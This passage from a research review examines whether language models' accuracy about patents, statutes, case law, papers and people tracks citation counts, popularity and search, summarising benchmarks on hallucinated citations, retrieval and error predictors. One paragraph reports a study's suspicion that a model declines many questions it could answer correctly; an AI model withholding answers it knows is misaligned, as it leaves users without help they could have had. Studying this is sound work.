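Citations from other patents could supply some of the missing repetition, but they may not be in the model's training data. The *SciTBERT* training text consists of claims, descriptions, summaries and figure descriptions, and leaves out the front page, where most citations appear. C4 kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. This rule would delete most entries in a list of references, along with many lines that give the patent's own filing date or assignee (the owner it names). Other developers use other rules, but if a model isn't trained on the citation lists, citation count can predict its accuracy only because highly cited patents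 also tend to be mentioned elsewhere, for example in court judgments, news articles or the descriptions in later patents.

Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, compared about 1.5 million US patents and found that most were nearly identical to at least one other in wording and structure. If well-known facts displace similar but rarer ones, as in the overshadowing experiments described earlier, a model could easily attribute an obscure patent to the owner of a famous one. Its accuracy on a patent would then depend on the fame of the most similar patent as well as on the patent's own citation count.

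### What tests of patent work measure

Wang and colleagues gave ten models the claims from patent applications and asked them to write an office action, the examiner's written report on whether to grant a patent. When the models had to write from memory, they often invented references, and their citations were far less accurate than when the researchers supplied search results or the real references.

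The researchers measured accuracy as the share of a model's references that appeared on a list of valid ones. A real and relevant patent missing from the list would count as an error, so the score doesn't show how many references the models made up. The researchers also didn't compare accuracy with the references' citation counts. That comparison would have the same selection problem as asking for suggested papers, because the models chose which patents to name.

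In *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models had access to a commercial patent search service. For each of 80 inventions, the model read a technical description and had to find the earlier patents that examiners had cited as the most damaging to its novelty. Recall, the share of those patents that the model found, ranged from 1.1 to 42.3 percent across 27 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that gives the model its task and runs its searches). The results for two of the seven models show how much the harness mattered:

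| Recall in novelty search | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.4% | not tested | 21.6% | 1.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 19.6% | 42.3% | 12.1% | 21.9% |

A model has the same weights in every harness, so differences along a row can't come from what it has memorised. They must come from how it searched, how it reported its results, or whether it finished, since cases that still failed after several attempts lower the score. Hu and colleagues could compare the citation counts of the patents the models found and missed, but this would show whether search favours well-known patents, not whether models remember them better.

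Whitlock and Wetzel (2026) also tested searching in *Hallucinations and Hits*. They tried five public chatbots on the kind of preliminary search an inventor might run, and concluded that a person needs to verify the results.

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing what models know, but they tested knowledge of technology in general. They showed models 5,000 pairs of similar patents and asked whether the two texts described the same patent. The correct answer was always no, and Llama 3.1 8B got about 70 percent of the pairs wrong. The researchers then had the model write questions about the background knowledge it would need, such as what a component does. The model answered these questions on its own in one condition and with passages from scientific papers in another.

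The model's own answers reduced its errors substantially, and the scientific passages added a smaller improvement. The researchers conclude that most errors occurred because the model did not use knowledge it already had.

Another possible explanation is that the added questions and answers, which were specific to each patent, made two similar texts look less alike without giving the model any useful information. Every pair was different, so anything that made the model answer "different" more often would look like better understanding. Some models also strongly tended to give one answer. Mistral 7B, for example, tended to answer yes both when asked if two patents were the same and when asked if they were different.

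Even if the researchers are right, their conclusion applies only to background knowledge, such as how a communication protocol works. The model was given both patent texts and never had to recall an owner, a date or a claim. The study is therefore not evidence that models have stored such details for most patents. It also did not compare patents by citation count.

### A study that would answer the question

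Researchers could sort patents from the official register of granted US patents into bands by citation count and draw at random from each band. Using the register would avoid a problem Smith and colleagues had with papers. They could not confidently match about 10 percent of the references in their citation analysis to a citation record, and the unmatched ones were disproportionately obscure.

The bands should contain the same mix of grant years and technology classes, since age and field both affect citation counts. Niimi found that GPT-4.1's accuracy about papers varied considerably between research areas, so a study that ignored field could mistake a difference between fields for an effect of citations. Matching patents on the number of countries where the owner applied would also help, because each foreign version repeats much of the same text and owners probably file more widely for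 their most valuable inventions. A study should count citations from applicants and examiners separately, because examiners' citations are probably a better sign that a patent is relevant.

Researchers would need about 1,100 patents per band to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 20 to 25 percent between two bands, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

The questions should cover the assignee, the filing date and the claims, and each has its own trap:

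- US patents have consecutive numbers, so a patent's number gives away its approximate date. Two patents that Whitlock and Wetzel cite are number 7,819,247, from October 2010, and number 10,709,044, from July 2020. A model could date most patents in between to within a year from those two facts alone. The question should therefore ask for the exact filing date, or identify the patent by its title and inventor.
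- A model could guess the assignee by naming a company that files many patents in the field. Researchers should compare its score with that of a program that always names the most common owner for the patent's class and year. They should also specify the owner at the time of grant, because patents change hands.
- Applicants often amend their claims during examination. A model that learned from published applications could accurately reproduce claims that the patent office never granted, so its answers need checking against both versions.

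The prompt should allow "I don't know" as an answer, and the results should give correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately for each band. Some questions should be about invented patents, as in the tests on court cases.

Finally, the study would have to separate citation from discussion. For each patent, researchers could count the documents in an open training corpus that mention it anywhere other than in a list of references. They could then fit a model such as

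$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\log(1+C) + m\log(1+W) + \text{controls}$$

where p is the probability of a correct answer, C is the number of patents that cite the patent, W is the number of documents that discuss it, and the controls include year, technology class and type of question. Suppose b is clearly positive when the equation leaves out W, but falls to about zero when W is included. Citation count would then predict accuracy mainly because highly cited patents get more discussion. If b stays positive, the citation lists themselves may help models learn, or the count of documents may have missed much of the discussion.

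The equation can separate the effects of citations (C) and discussion (W) only if the two don't always rise together. The sample should therefore include extra patents with many citations but little discussion, and others with few citations but a lot of discussion, perhaps because of a lawsuit.

The two Comma models, which the Common Pile team trained on its public collection, would be a good place to start because researchers could count W in the actual training text. But these models have only 7 billion parameters and may contain too little information about individual patents for any pattern to appear. Researchers would need to test larger models too, but they could only estimate W for those with private training data.

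## Do larger models and search tools remove the pattern?

A newer system can make fewer false statements about obscure sources because it recalls more of them, declines to answer more often, or looks the answer up. Larger models recall more obscure facts, and the best current ones almost never invent statutes from memory. But even very large models recall few of the most obscure facts, and systems with search still make mistakes about the sources they find.

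### Larger models recall more obscure facts

The most detailed evidence on recall comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a benchmark by Bojie Li with 1,400 short factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. A language model generated most of the easy questions. Li took the hard ones from Wikidata (a public database of facts) and indexes of computer science publications, because a model can only generate questions about facts it has learned.

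The tiers group questions by the smallest of six models that answers them correctly. The first tier contains questions that the smallest model got right, and the seventh contains those that all six got wrong. The last column gives the average rise in accuracy when a model has ten times as many parameters.

| Tier | First model to answer correctly | Example | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
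| 1 | Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | The capital of Norway | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 (7.6 billion) | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 (32 billion) | The year of the Battle of Hastings | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 (235 billion) | The research field of Peter Druschel | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | The year Eliot, Maine, was founded | 22.4 points |
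| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | The research field of Jeffrey Helt | 7.7 points |
| 7 | None | The country where Tadekho Hill is | 2.2 points |

Li fitted these gains to 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights and therefore the size. They range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Average accuracy over the seven tiers rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of size:

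$$\text{accuracy} = \text{constant} + 0.159 \log_{10} N$$

A model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 points higher, and one with twice as many scores about 5 points higher. A line relating score to the logarithm of the number of parameters explains 91 percent of the variation between models.

Larger models narrow the gap between famous and obscure facts only up to a certain level of obscurity. According to the table, a tenfold increase in size shrinks the gap between tiers 1 and 4 by about 22 points, because small models already get most tier 1 facts right, but it widens the gap between tiers 4 and 7 by about 27 points. The curve that Smith and colleagues fitted to suggested references levels off at perfect quality for every topic, which implies that the gap eventually closes, but the models they tested were far from that point on narrow topics.

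Part of the trend in Li's results is built in, because Li used six models of different sizes to determine which questions count as hard. Li also dropped about 15 percent of the candidate questions for the harder tiers because a smaller model had answered correctly and a larger one had not. These questions may well be ambiguous, as Li argues, but they also go against the trend. SimpleQA is a better check because it is a separate set of factual questions that was not selected using those six models. SimpleQA scores rose with size almost as regularly, although Li could find published scores for only ten of the models in the study.

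### Newer models of the same size know little more

If developers had found ways to store facts more efficiently, a 2026 model would answer more factual questions correctly than a 2023 model of the same size. Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, but the 95 percent confidence interval (−0.04 to 0.33) includes zero.

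The yearly change in scores on Li's benchmark is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the top of the interval is 4 points a year. Progress on reasoning tests has been much faster. By one estimate, known as the Densing Law, the number of parameters a model needs to reach a given level of performance halves every three and a half months. At that pace, scores on Li's benchmark would have risen by about 15 points a year.

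The benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", so it could miss some progress. If newer models decline to answer more often when their confidence is low, their scores may understate their factual knowledge.

Letting a model think before it answers raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models. The benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7. This fits Calderon and colleagues' distinction between facts a model fails to recall and facts it never stored, with the most obscure facts mostly in the second group.

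The best models now answer 22 to 28 percent of the tier 7 questions correctly. An earlier version of the study, which subtracted points for wrong answers, reported scores near zero for every model. Li removed the penalty after two outside reviewers questioned the scoring. Some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses, and Li found nine questions that are too easy for the tier.

### Researchers with few citations

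Of the 1,400 questions, 345 ask about computer scientists, whom Li sampled by citation count. The model has to name the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't do this reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. These are the average recognition rates across 140 models:

| Citations to the researcher's work | Researchers | Recognition rate |
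|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

Recognition rises steadily with citations, as accuracy about authors did in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues. But the averages combine small and large models, so they don't show whether recognition rises less steeply for the largest ones. The citation counts also cover all of a researcher's work, so someone with 500 citations may have no single paper with more than 50.

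Li remarks that models can respond entirely differently to two researchers with similar citation metrics. They tend to recognise people whose work has had a broad impact, and often fail to recognise people whose citations are spread over many incremental papers. The data support the first of these tendencies. Researchers connected with very popular software, or with a tool that has its own Wikipedia page, had recognition rates of at least 86 percent whatever their citation count.

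At the other extreme, some researchers have more than 10,000 citations, yet fewer than a quarter of the models recognised them. A few of these cases are errors in the data. Li examined 20 researchers more closely and found that at least two of the highly cited but little-recognised ones had the citation counts of namesakes in other fields.

### Abstaining instead of inventing

A model can also stop making false statements about obscure sources by declining to answer, without learning anything new about them. In the three hardest tiers, when GPT-4.1 failed to give a correct answer, it gave a false one 98 to 99 percent of the time. The smallest GPT-5 models did so 3 to 4 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11 percent.

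This caution seems to lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85 percent of the tier 5 questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, declined 15 percent. Overall, Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 percent and the older model scored 72.6 percent. Li suspects that Sonnet 4 knows at least as much and withholds many answers it could have given correctly, though the scores alone can't prove this. A model that often declines to answer could therefore seem to know less about obscure sources than it does.

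*NitiBench+* tested how often models invent sources when they have to cite law from memory. The researchers gave 33 models 500 questions based on decisions of Thai courts, then checked whether each cited section of a statute exists. The results from November 2026 cover an enormous range:

| Model, answering from memory | Sections that don't exist |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
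| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

Together, the 33 models invented 19,815 citations. In 16,209 of them even the law itself was fictitious, and most of those came from the two Nemotron models. (The percentages are a fairer comparison than the totals, because the researchers ran some models three times and others once.)

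However, it is fairly easy to cite a statute section that exists. Sections usually have consecutive numbers, so a random number within a code's approximate range will nearly always match a real section. A made-up volume and page number for a court decision is much less likely to match the case name beside it. The Thai collection also has only about 106,000 sections, while Harvard's collection of American case law has 6.7 million decisions.

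A model that cites only real sections of law may still misidentify the ones that govern a case. The study compared the sections that models cited from memory with those the court relied on, using F1 on a scale of 0 to 1. The 13 proprietary models scored between 0.12 and 0.60.

Invention rates for American case law have not fallen steadily, at least among the models that most people can use for free. Liu and colleagues ran drafting tests on eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The error rate fell to 1.23 percent in mid-2024 but rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1. The rise is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

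A difference of a few percentage points in the error rate matters a good deal in a document with many citations. If errors occur independently, a brief with 20 citations has a 22 percent chance of containing at least one error at the lower rate and a 74 percent chance at the higher rate. Newer models also put more citations in each document.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson limit this conclusion to free and low-cost models in a summary of the research, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* The conclusion means that users can't assume a newer model is safer, but it doesn't contradict the Thai results, where the lowest rates came from some of the most expensive models available.

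### Are obscure sources simply left out?

If models have mostly stopped inventing sources, they might now fail by omitting the ones they don't know. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *GPBAM*. They had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law, without access to statutes, and compared the provisions each opinion cited with those in the reference solution.

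On average, 56 percent of the provisions a model cited were also in the reference solution (precision), but the model cited only 16 percent of the provisions in the solution (recall). A model cited about 14 or 15 provisions, and eight of them were among the 52 in the solution. The other six or seven aren't necessarily wrong, since a good opinion can cite different provisions from the solution. The researchers conclude that incomplete coverage is the main failure.

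These averages come mostly from open-weight models, many of them small. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did much better, with an overlap score of 40 percent. This score is the number of provisions that the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It cannot exceed recall, so Claude Opus 5 must have cited at least 40 percent of the solution's provisions.

The strongest models in *NitiBench+* made the opposite mistake. When they could search the statutes, all 13 proprietary models found most of the sections the court had relied on (recall of 0.69 to 0.88) but added many others (precision of 0.36 to 0.61). Several weaker models did leave out much of the relevant law. For example, Gemma 4 31B had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.46.

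Search and the length of the answer key probably both account for some of this difference. The Thai cases have between five and six citations each, so a model that always listed 15 provisions would cite too many there and far too few in the German exam. Omission is clearly common among weaker models, but it doesn't seem to be the main remaining problem for the best ones.

If models mainly left out little-cited provisions, an error count based only on what they say would miss the gap between those provisions and prominent ones. Neither study compares the citation counts of the provisions that models included and omitted.

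Al Zubaer and colleagues also asked the models to recite 200 provisions word for word, but they chose only frequently cited ones, so this test can't show whether prominence matters either. It does show that frequent citation isn't enough for a model to learn a text. On the 100 provisions that German courts cite most, Claude Opus 5 scored 90 out of 100 for matching the official wording, but the median model scored only 17. We would expect this if courts mostly cite a provision by number and seldom quote it in full.

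### Looking the answer up

Retrieval should help most with obscure sources, because the model can read the document instead of relying on what it learned in training. Early legal products fell well short of this. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on 202 questions between March and May 2024. The companies had advertised that retrieval would avoid or nearly eliminate hallucinations.

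The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. By this standard, the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65 percent of them accurately. Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only a library of practice guides, gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent.

Many of the errors concerned real cases, and they weren't confined to obscure ones. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court decision *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. Lexis+ AI presented the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Court overruled *Casey*, one of its most famous decisions of recent decades, in 2022.

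Newer models use search tools better. In *NitiBench+*, a panel of three models graded each answer from 0 to 10 using the rubric of the Thai bar examination. Searching raised the scores of 27 of the 33 models. Claude Fable 5.1 gained only 0.38 points, from 7.40 to 7.78, because it already did well from memory. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 2.60 points, from 3.79 to 6.39. Six models scored slightly lower with the search tool, and four of them never used it.

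With search, the proprietary models' citations matched the court's with an F1 of 0.46 to 0.66. When the researchers put the court's sections in the prompt, F1 rose to between 0.86 and 0.92. Search therefore left a large gap in identifying the right law, as it did in the International Court of Justice tests described earlier.

Al Zubaer and colleagues found smaller benefits when they tried eight retrieval methods with seven models. The largest improvement was 4.1 points out of 100, and three models didn't improve significantly with any method. But they gave each model a single batch of 10 or 50 passages, while the proprietary models in the Thai test searched between 5 and 46 times per case. Ten passages could contain at most about 19 percent of the provisions in a German solution, and those retrieved actually contained between 3.5 and 9.6 percent.

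Supplying the text of nearly all the provisions that the solution cited raised scores by only 2 to 6 points, so better search would not have solved the whole problem. Most of the remaining difficulty must lie in deciding how the law applies to the facts.

### Finding the right version

A search tool can return the right provision and still mislead the model if the law has changed. *NitiBench+* measured how common such changes are by comparing the statutes cited in 156,650 Thai decisions with the text in force in September 2026.

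| Court | Decisions citing law that has since changed |
|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court | 62.4% |
| Administrative Courts | 42.6% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 23.3% |
| All four | 50.7% |

The Supreme Court's figure is high partly because the court relies on legal codes that parliament has amended bit by bit for decades. Even frequently cited provisions evidently go out of date.

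To see how much the version matters, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models the correct sections for each case, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they read now. The current text lowered the score by 0.45 points out of 10 where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, but had no effect where only the wording had changed. The loss was 0.79 points for repealed provisions, which have no current text.

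The models cited nearly the same section numbers with either text. On questions where the rule had changed, F1 differed by only 0.04. Someone who checked only whether the model cited the right section would therefore miss most of these errors.

### Does search itself favour prominent sources?

Giving a model a search tool could bring the prominence effect back if search engines tend to return famous documents. A web search engine that ranks pages by their links, as Google did from the start, favours prominent pages. Many legal retrieval systems instead compare the text of the question with the text of each document, which does not directly favour heavily cited documents. None of the tests in this section breaks down its search results by citation count, so they provide only indirect evidence.

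In Rao and Callison-Burch's test of reference details, models that could search the web still made more errors on little-cited papers than on highly cited ones. This is the clearest sign that the pattern can persist when models can search. It is unclear from this result whether the search engine ranked the little-cited papers too low, its index left them out, or the models made mistakes after finding them.

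Missing documents were a serious problem in the German tests. State law made up 39 percent of the provisions in the reference solutions, but the standard collection of federal statutes contains none. No search method could find those provisions until Al Zubaer and colleagues added Bavarian law to the index.

After that, a search that returned ten passages found 4.3 percent of the cited state provisions. The overall rate was 3.5 percent, which implies about 3.0 percent for the rest.

 

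Once the index contained state law, the search was no worse at finding it than at finding other provisions. This comparison is by type of law rather than citation count, but it suggests that gaps in an index can matter more than how a search tool ranks the indexed documents.

Similar gaps affect American case law. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the web and legal databases and asked it to find errors they had inserted into legal briefs. It caught every citation to a nonexistent case but only 18.2 percent of the wrong page references, largely because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. Liu and colleagues add that many opinions are available only through paid services, and some are missing even from those. Famous decisions are easy to find for free, so these gaps probably affect obscure ones more.

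What a model learned in training also affects what it finds, because the model usually writes the search queries. In the German tests, having a model turn each case into a few legal concepts or questions tripled the share of relevant provisions among the top 50 results, compared with searching for the raw text of the case. If a model has learned only the best-known doctrines in a field, its queries may never cover the others.

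Some search methods may favour much-cited sources more directly. One of the German methods first searched for summaries of court decisions, then retrieved the statutes those decisions cited. It could find a provision through any decision that cited it, so a provision cited in hundreds of decisions had more chances of being found than one cited in a single decision.

Prominence could still matter after a search succeeds. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may have seen so much text about a general rule that it follows the rule even when the retrieved document describes an exception. They did not test this explanation.

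Search tools don't always return famous sources. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned a real but unpublished opinion by someone else, which only one unrelated decision had cited. A direct test of prominence bias would use pairs of documents that answer a question equally well, one highly cited and one not, and record which the search tool ranks higher.

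## How good a predictor is centrality compared with the alternatives?

A source's citation count is a convenient warning sign because anyone can look it up before asking a model about the source. Other signals are also easy to get, such as the year of publication, how often the web mentions the source, and how confident the model seems. The studies that compare such signals on the same questions measure the popularity of people, films and songs, not the centrality of cited sources. Their results suggest that a citation count would separate right answers from wrong ones moderately well, but would add little for anyone who can already see the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

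### Ranking sources and estimating probabilities

A predictor has to rank sources so that the model makes more errors on the ones ranked as riskier. It should also support a usable probability, such as a 30 percent chance that the model will name the wrong judge. Researchers can convert citation counts into probabilities by fitting a curve to answers they have checked, as Zhong and colleagues did for papers. Even then, the predictor is worth using only if it adds information beyond signals that are easier to obtain.

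The usual measure of how well a predictor ranks answers is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model is right about sources with 900, 120 and 15 citations and wrong about sources with 40 and 3. The right answer concerns the more cited source in five of the six possible pairs (all but 15 against 40), so ranking by citation count gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

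AUROC depends only on order, so putting citation counts on a logarithmic or percentile scale doesn't change it. It does depend heavily on which sources are compared, because ranking *Roe* against an uncited insurance ruling is much easier than ranking two insurance rulings. A tied pair counts as half correct. Uncited sources all tie on both citation count and PageRank, so neither measure can rank the most obscure sources against one another.

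A model's confidence can rank its answers well and still be far from the probability that they are correct. *Popular but Wrong* shows this for six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on questions about films, songs and basketball players. The models gave their wrong answers an average probability of 0.765. A correction fitted to questions with known answers cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 36 points to 5, but the AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed at 0.84. Adding a count of the Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject and the model's answer raised the AUROC to 0.877 and left the gap at 5 points.

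### Does network structure add to a raw count?

The closest work on this question uses knowledge graphs instead of citation networks. A knowledge graph links entities, such as people, drugs and countries, through facts, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". An entity's degree is its number of links, which is similar to a citation count but includes links in both directions.

*A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) turned each fact from five graphs into a sentence and asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether it was true or false. An entity's knowledge score is the share of its facts that the model judged true. Three of the graphs were general ones based on Wikipedia or its sister database Wikidata, one covered drugs and diseases, and one covered American politics.

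The average score rose with degree in every graph. It rose only slowly in a graph built from Wikipedia abstracts, probably because models were trained on a good deal of text about even its least connected entities. Scores generally rose with PageRank too. Other measures predicted scores less well. Betweenness, which is high for entities that lie on many of the shortest paths between others, was associated with higher scores in the drug graph but had little relation to scores in the general ones.

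The researchers plotted each measure separately. Entities with many links usually also have a high PageRank, so the plots don't show whether PageRank is a better predictor than a simple count of links.

The scoring can also overstate what a model knows. Every statement in the test was true, so a model that always answered True would get a perfect score. A constant tendency to agree would raise all the scores equally, so it could not create a link between centrality and score. But a model might agree more readily when it recognises the names, and it would then also accept false statements about well-connected entities. Including false statements would have tested for this, as the invented cases did in the tests of court decisions.

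### Learning from the neighbours

Sahu and colleagues also asked whether linked entities have similar scores, a pattern they call knowledge homophily. For an entity v with score K(v) and a set of neighbours N(v), homophily is

$$H(v) = 1 - \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} |K(v)-K(u)|$$

If an entity scores 0.8 and its three neighbours score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their average is 0.17, so H is 0.83.

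Most entities had a homophily of around 0.8. Random scores would give about 0.67, because two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average. *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a better test, replacing each entity's neighbours with the same number of random entities. Real neighbours were more alike than random ones, and the difference was too large to be chance.

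However, part of the similarity comes from how the scores are calculated. A fact that joins two entities counts towards both their scores, so if neither has any other facts, their scores must be identical. The comparison with random entities doesn't remove this problem, because random entities seldom share a fact.

If neighbours are alike, researchers could test a model on some entities and infer how it would do on the rest. Sahu and colleagues did this with a graph neural network, a program that makes predictions about each item in a network from the item's own features and those of its neighbours. Here the features were numerical representations of the entities' names. They trained the program on entities whose scores they had measured, then used it to predict the scores of the others.

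The researchers used a predictor to find facts that two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, failed to recall. They limited themselves to 4,000 facts per graph. They trained the predictor on 800 facts about randomly chosen entities, then chose the other 3,200 from facts about the entities with the lowest predicted scores.

| How the researchers chose the facts | Unknown to the model | Out of 4,000 |
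|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.4% | 2,176 |
| Predictor using names only | 57.4% | 2,296 |
| Predictor using names and links | 61.2% | 2,448 |

The links therefore added 3.8 points to what the names could predict, and they helped in nine of the ten combinations of graph and model. The totals slightly understate the benefit because they include the 800 opening facts. If about 54 percent of those were unknown, then about 63 percent of the facts that the graph-based predictor chose were unknown.

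The study does not compare against the simple rule of picking facts about the entities with the fewest links, which is the simplest alternative. Since scores rise with the number of links, that rule might achieve much of the gain.

Sahu and colleagues list citation networks among those they have not tested. A graph-based predictor could be useful there because it could distinguish between sources that nobody has cited. Two uncited district court rulings have the same citation count, but one might cite famous free-speech cases and the other forgotten insurance disputes. If homophily holds for case law, the language model should do better on the ruling that cites famous cases.

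### Popularity against the model's own signals

*Popular but Wrong* provides a useful comparison because it tests many signals on the same questions. These are the percentages of answers that each signal sorted correctly into right and wrong, averaged over the models:

| Signal | Films | Songs | Basketball | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject | 70.3 | 68.3 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
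| Model's statement that it can answer | 65.0 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| Agreement across repeated answers | 79.3 | 83.5 | 67.2 | 76.7 |
| Probability of the answer | 81.9 | 80.7 | 68.7 | 77.1 |
| Documents mentioning subject and answer | 87.6 | 87.3 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| Probability plus subject's popularity | 83.2 | 81.8 | 68.7 | 77.9 |
| Probability plus subject-and-answer count | 89.5 | 88.4 | 69.9 | 82.6 |

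Popularity here is the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the subject. Like a citation count, it describes the source and doesn't depend on the answer. Popularity did much worse than the probability of the answer, and adding it to that probability improved the sorting by less than one point.

The count of documents that mention both the subject and the model's answer was far more useful for films and songs. It did poorly on basketball, where the questions asked for players' birthplaces, because few documents mention a player together with a city. It also can't be computed until the model has answered, so it can't be used to flag likely errors in advance.

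Popularity was a better predictor in a study of people's parents, spouses and birth dates. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) put 12,293 such prompts to Llama 3 8B and divided its errors into two kinds. They blocked the internal connections that carry information from the person's name to the answer, and measured how much the model's output changed. If it changed more than for the average correct answer, they classed the error as a false association. For example, a model might give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago because his name often appears near the city's. The other errors depended little on the name, as when a model guesses a birthplace for someone who barely appears in its training data.

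The table gives the AUROC for each kind of error. The last column combines the two according to how often they occurred (1,406 false associations and 7,381 guesses).

| Signal | Guesses | False associations | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Agreement across five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
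| Best probe of internal activity | 0.93 | 0.69 | not comparable |

Page views, which anyone could have looked up beforehand, ranked the answers as well as the model's own probabilities did. The people in this study probably varied more in fame than the films and players in the other study, which would make popularity a better guide here. The two studies also measure popularity and success differently.

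Page views predicted false associations no better than chance. These errors made up 1 percent of answers about the least-viewed people and 14 percent of answers about the most-viewed. Cheang and colleagues conclude that their results contradict earlier work linking popularity to accuracy, but this goes too far, because the total error rate fell from 95 percent among the least-viewed people to 48 percent among the most-viewed. Their method of dividing the errors also exaggerates the contrast, because answers depend more on the name when the person is well known. The last column doesn't have this problem.

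How much popularity predicts also varies between models. *Beyond Questions* compared three models on 600 entities, which it grouped by the number of statements about each on Wikidata, a measure much like degree. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports recall, the share of the reference facts that a model produced, and precision, the share of its statements that were correct:

| | Recall, least to most popular | Precision, least to most popular |
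|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24%, 29%, 39% | 76%, 75%, 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26%, 28%, 36% | 51%, 51%, 63% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8%, 6%, 8% | 51%, 53%, 54% |

GPT-5.4 produced many more of the facts about popular entities than about less popular ones, but its statements about popular entities were only slightly more likely to be correct. Popularity would therefore have been a poor guide to which of its statements to check, though a better one for DeepSeek V3.2. If citation counts behave the same way, a citation threshold chosen for one model could be useless for another.

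### Counting mentions directly

Centrality stands in for mentions in the training text, which researchers can also count directly. How well this works depends on what they count. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched the 1.3 trillion tokens behind the open RedPajama models for short word sequences from each question and answer. On general-knowledge questions, the counts for the question predicted hallucination with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

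Combining the counts with answer probabilities helped a little. On one set of trivia questions, the share of answers sorted correctly rose from 76 to 78 percent. On a set of search questions, it rose from 64 to 73 percent, but those results varied so much between random splits of the data that the size of the gain is uncertain.

Counting phrases is crude, since a common phrase can appear millions of times in text that never mentions the fact in question. Counting passages that mention both the subject and the correct answer works better. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models and tools for tracing facts back to training text, found that this count correlated more strongly with accuracy than the subject's Wikipedia page views did. But it requires knowing the correct answer, so it is more useful for explaining errors than for predicting them.

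Network position is a rather loose substitute for counts of mentions or page views. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these measures for 35,868 entities in a graph of Wikipedia facts. The rank correlation between an entity's number of incoming links and how often its name appeared in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles was 0.31. Between incoming links and page views, it was 0.24. Dell Technologies, for example, had at least 15 incoming links but appeared only once in the sample. Citation counts may follow mentions more closely, because a citation is itself a mention, but these low correlations are a reason to check that before relying on it.

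### Date, field and jurisdiction

The publication date is the easiest signal to obtain. A model can't have learned about a source published after its training cut-off, so any such source is high-risk. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tried to predict which questions concerned events after the cut-off. Predictions from the wording alone were about 95 percent right, largely because the questions often mentioned the year. Adding the models' internal activity raised accuracy by only 3 points.

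Date is useful within the training period too, since models did worst on the oldest and newest Supreme Court decisions.

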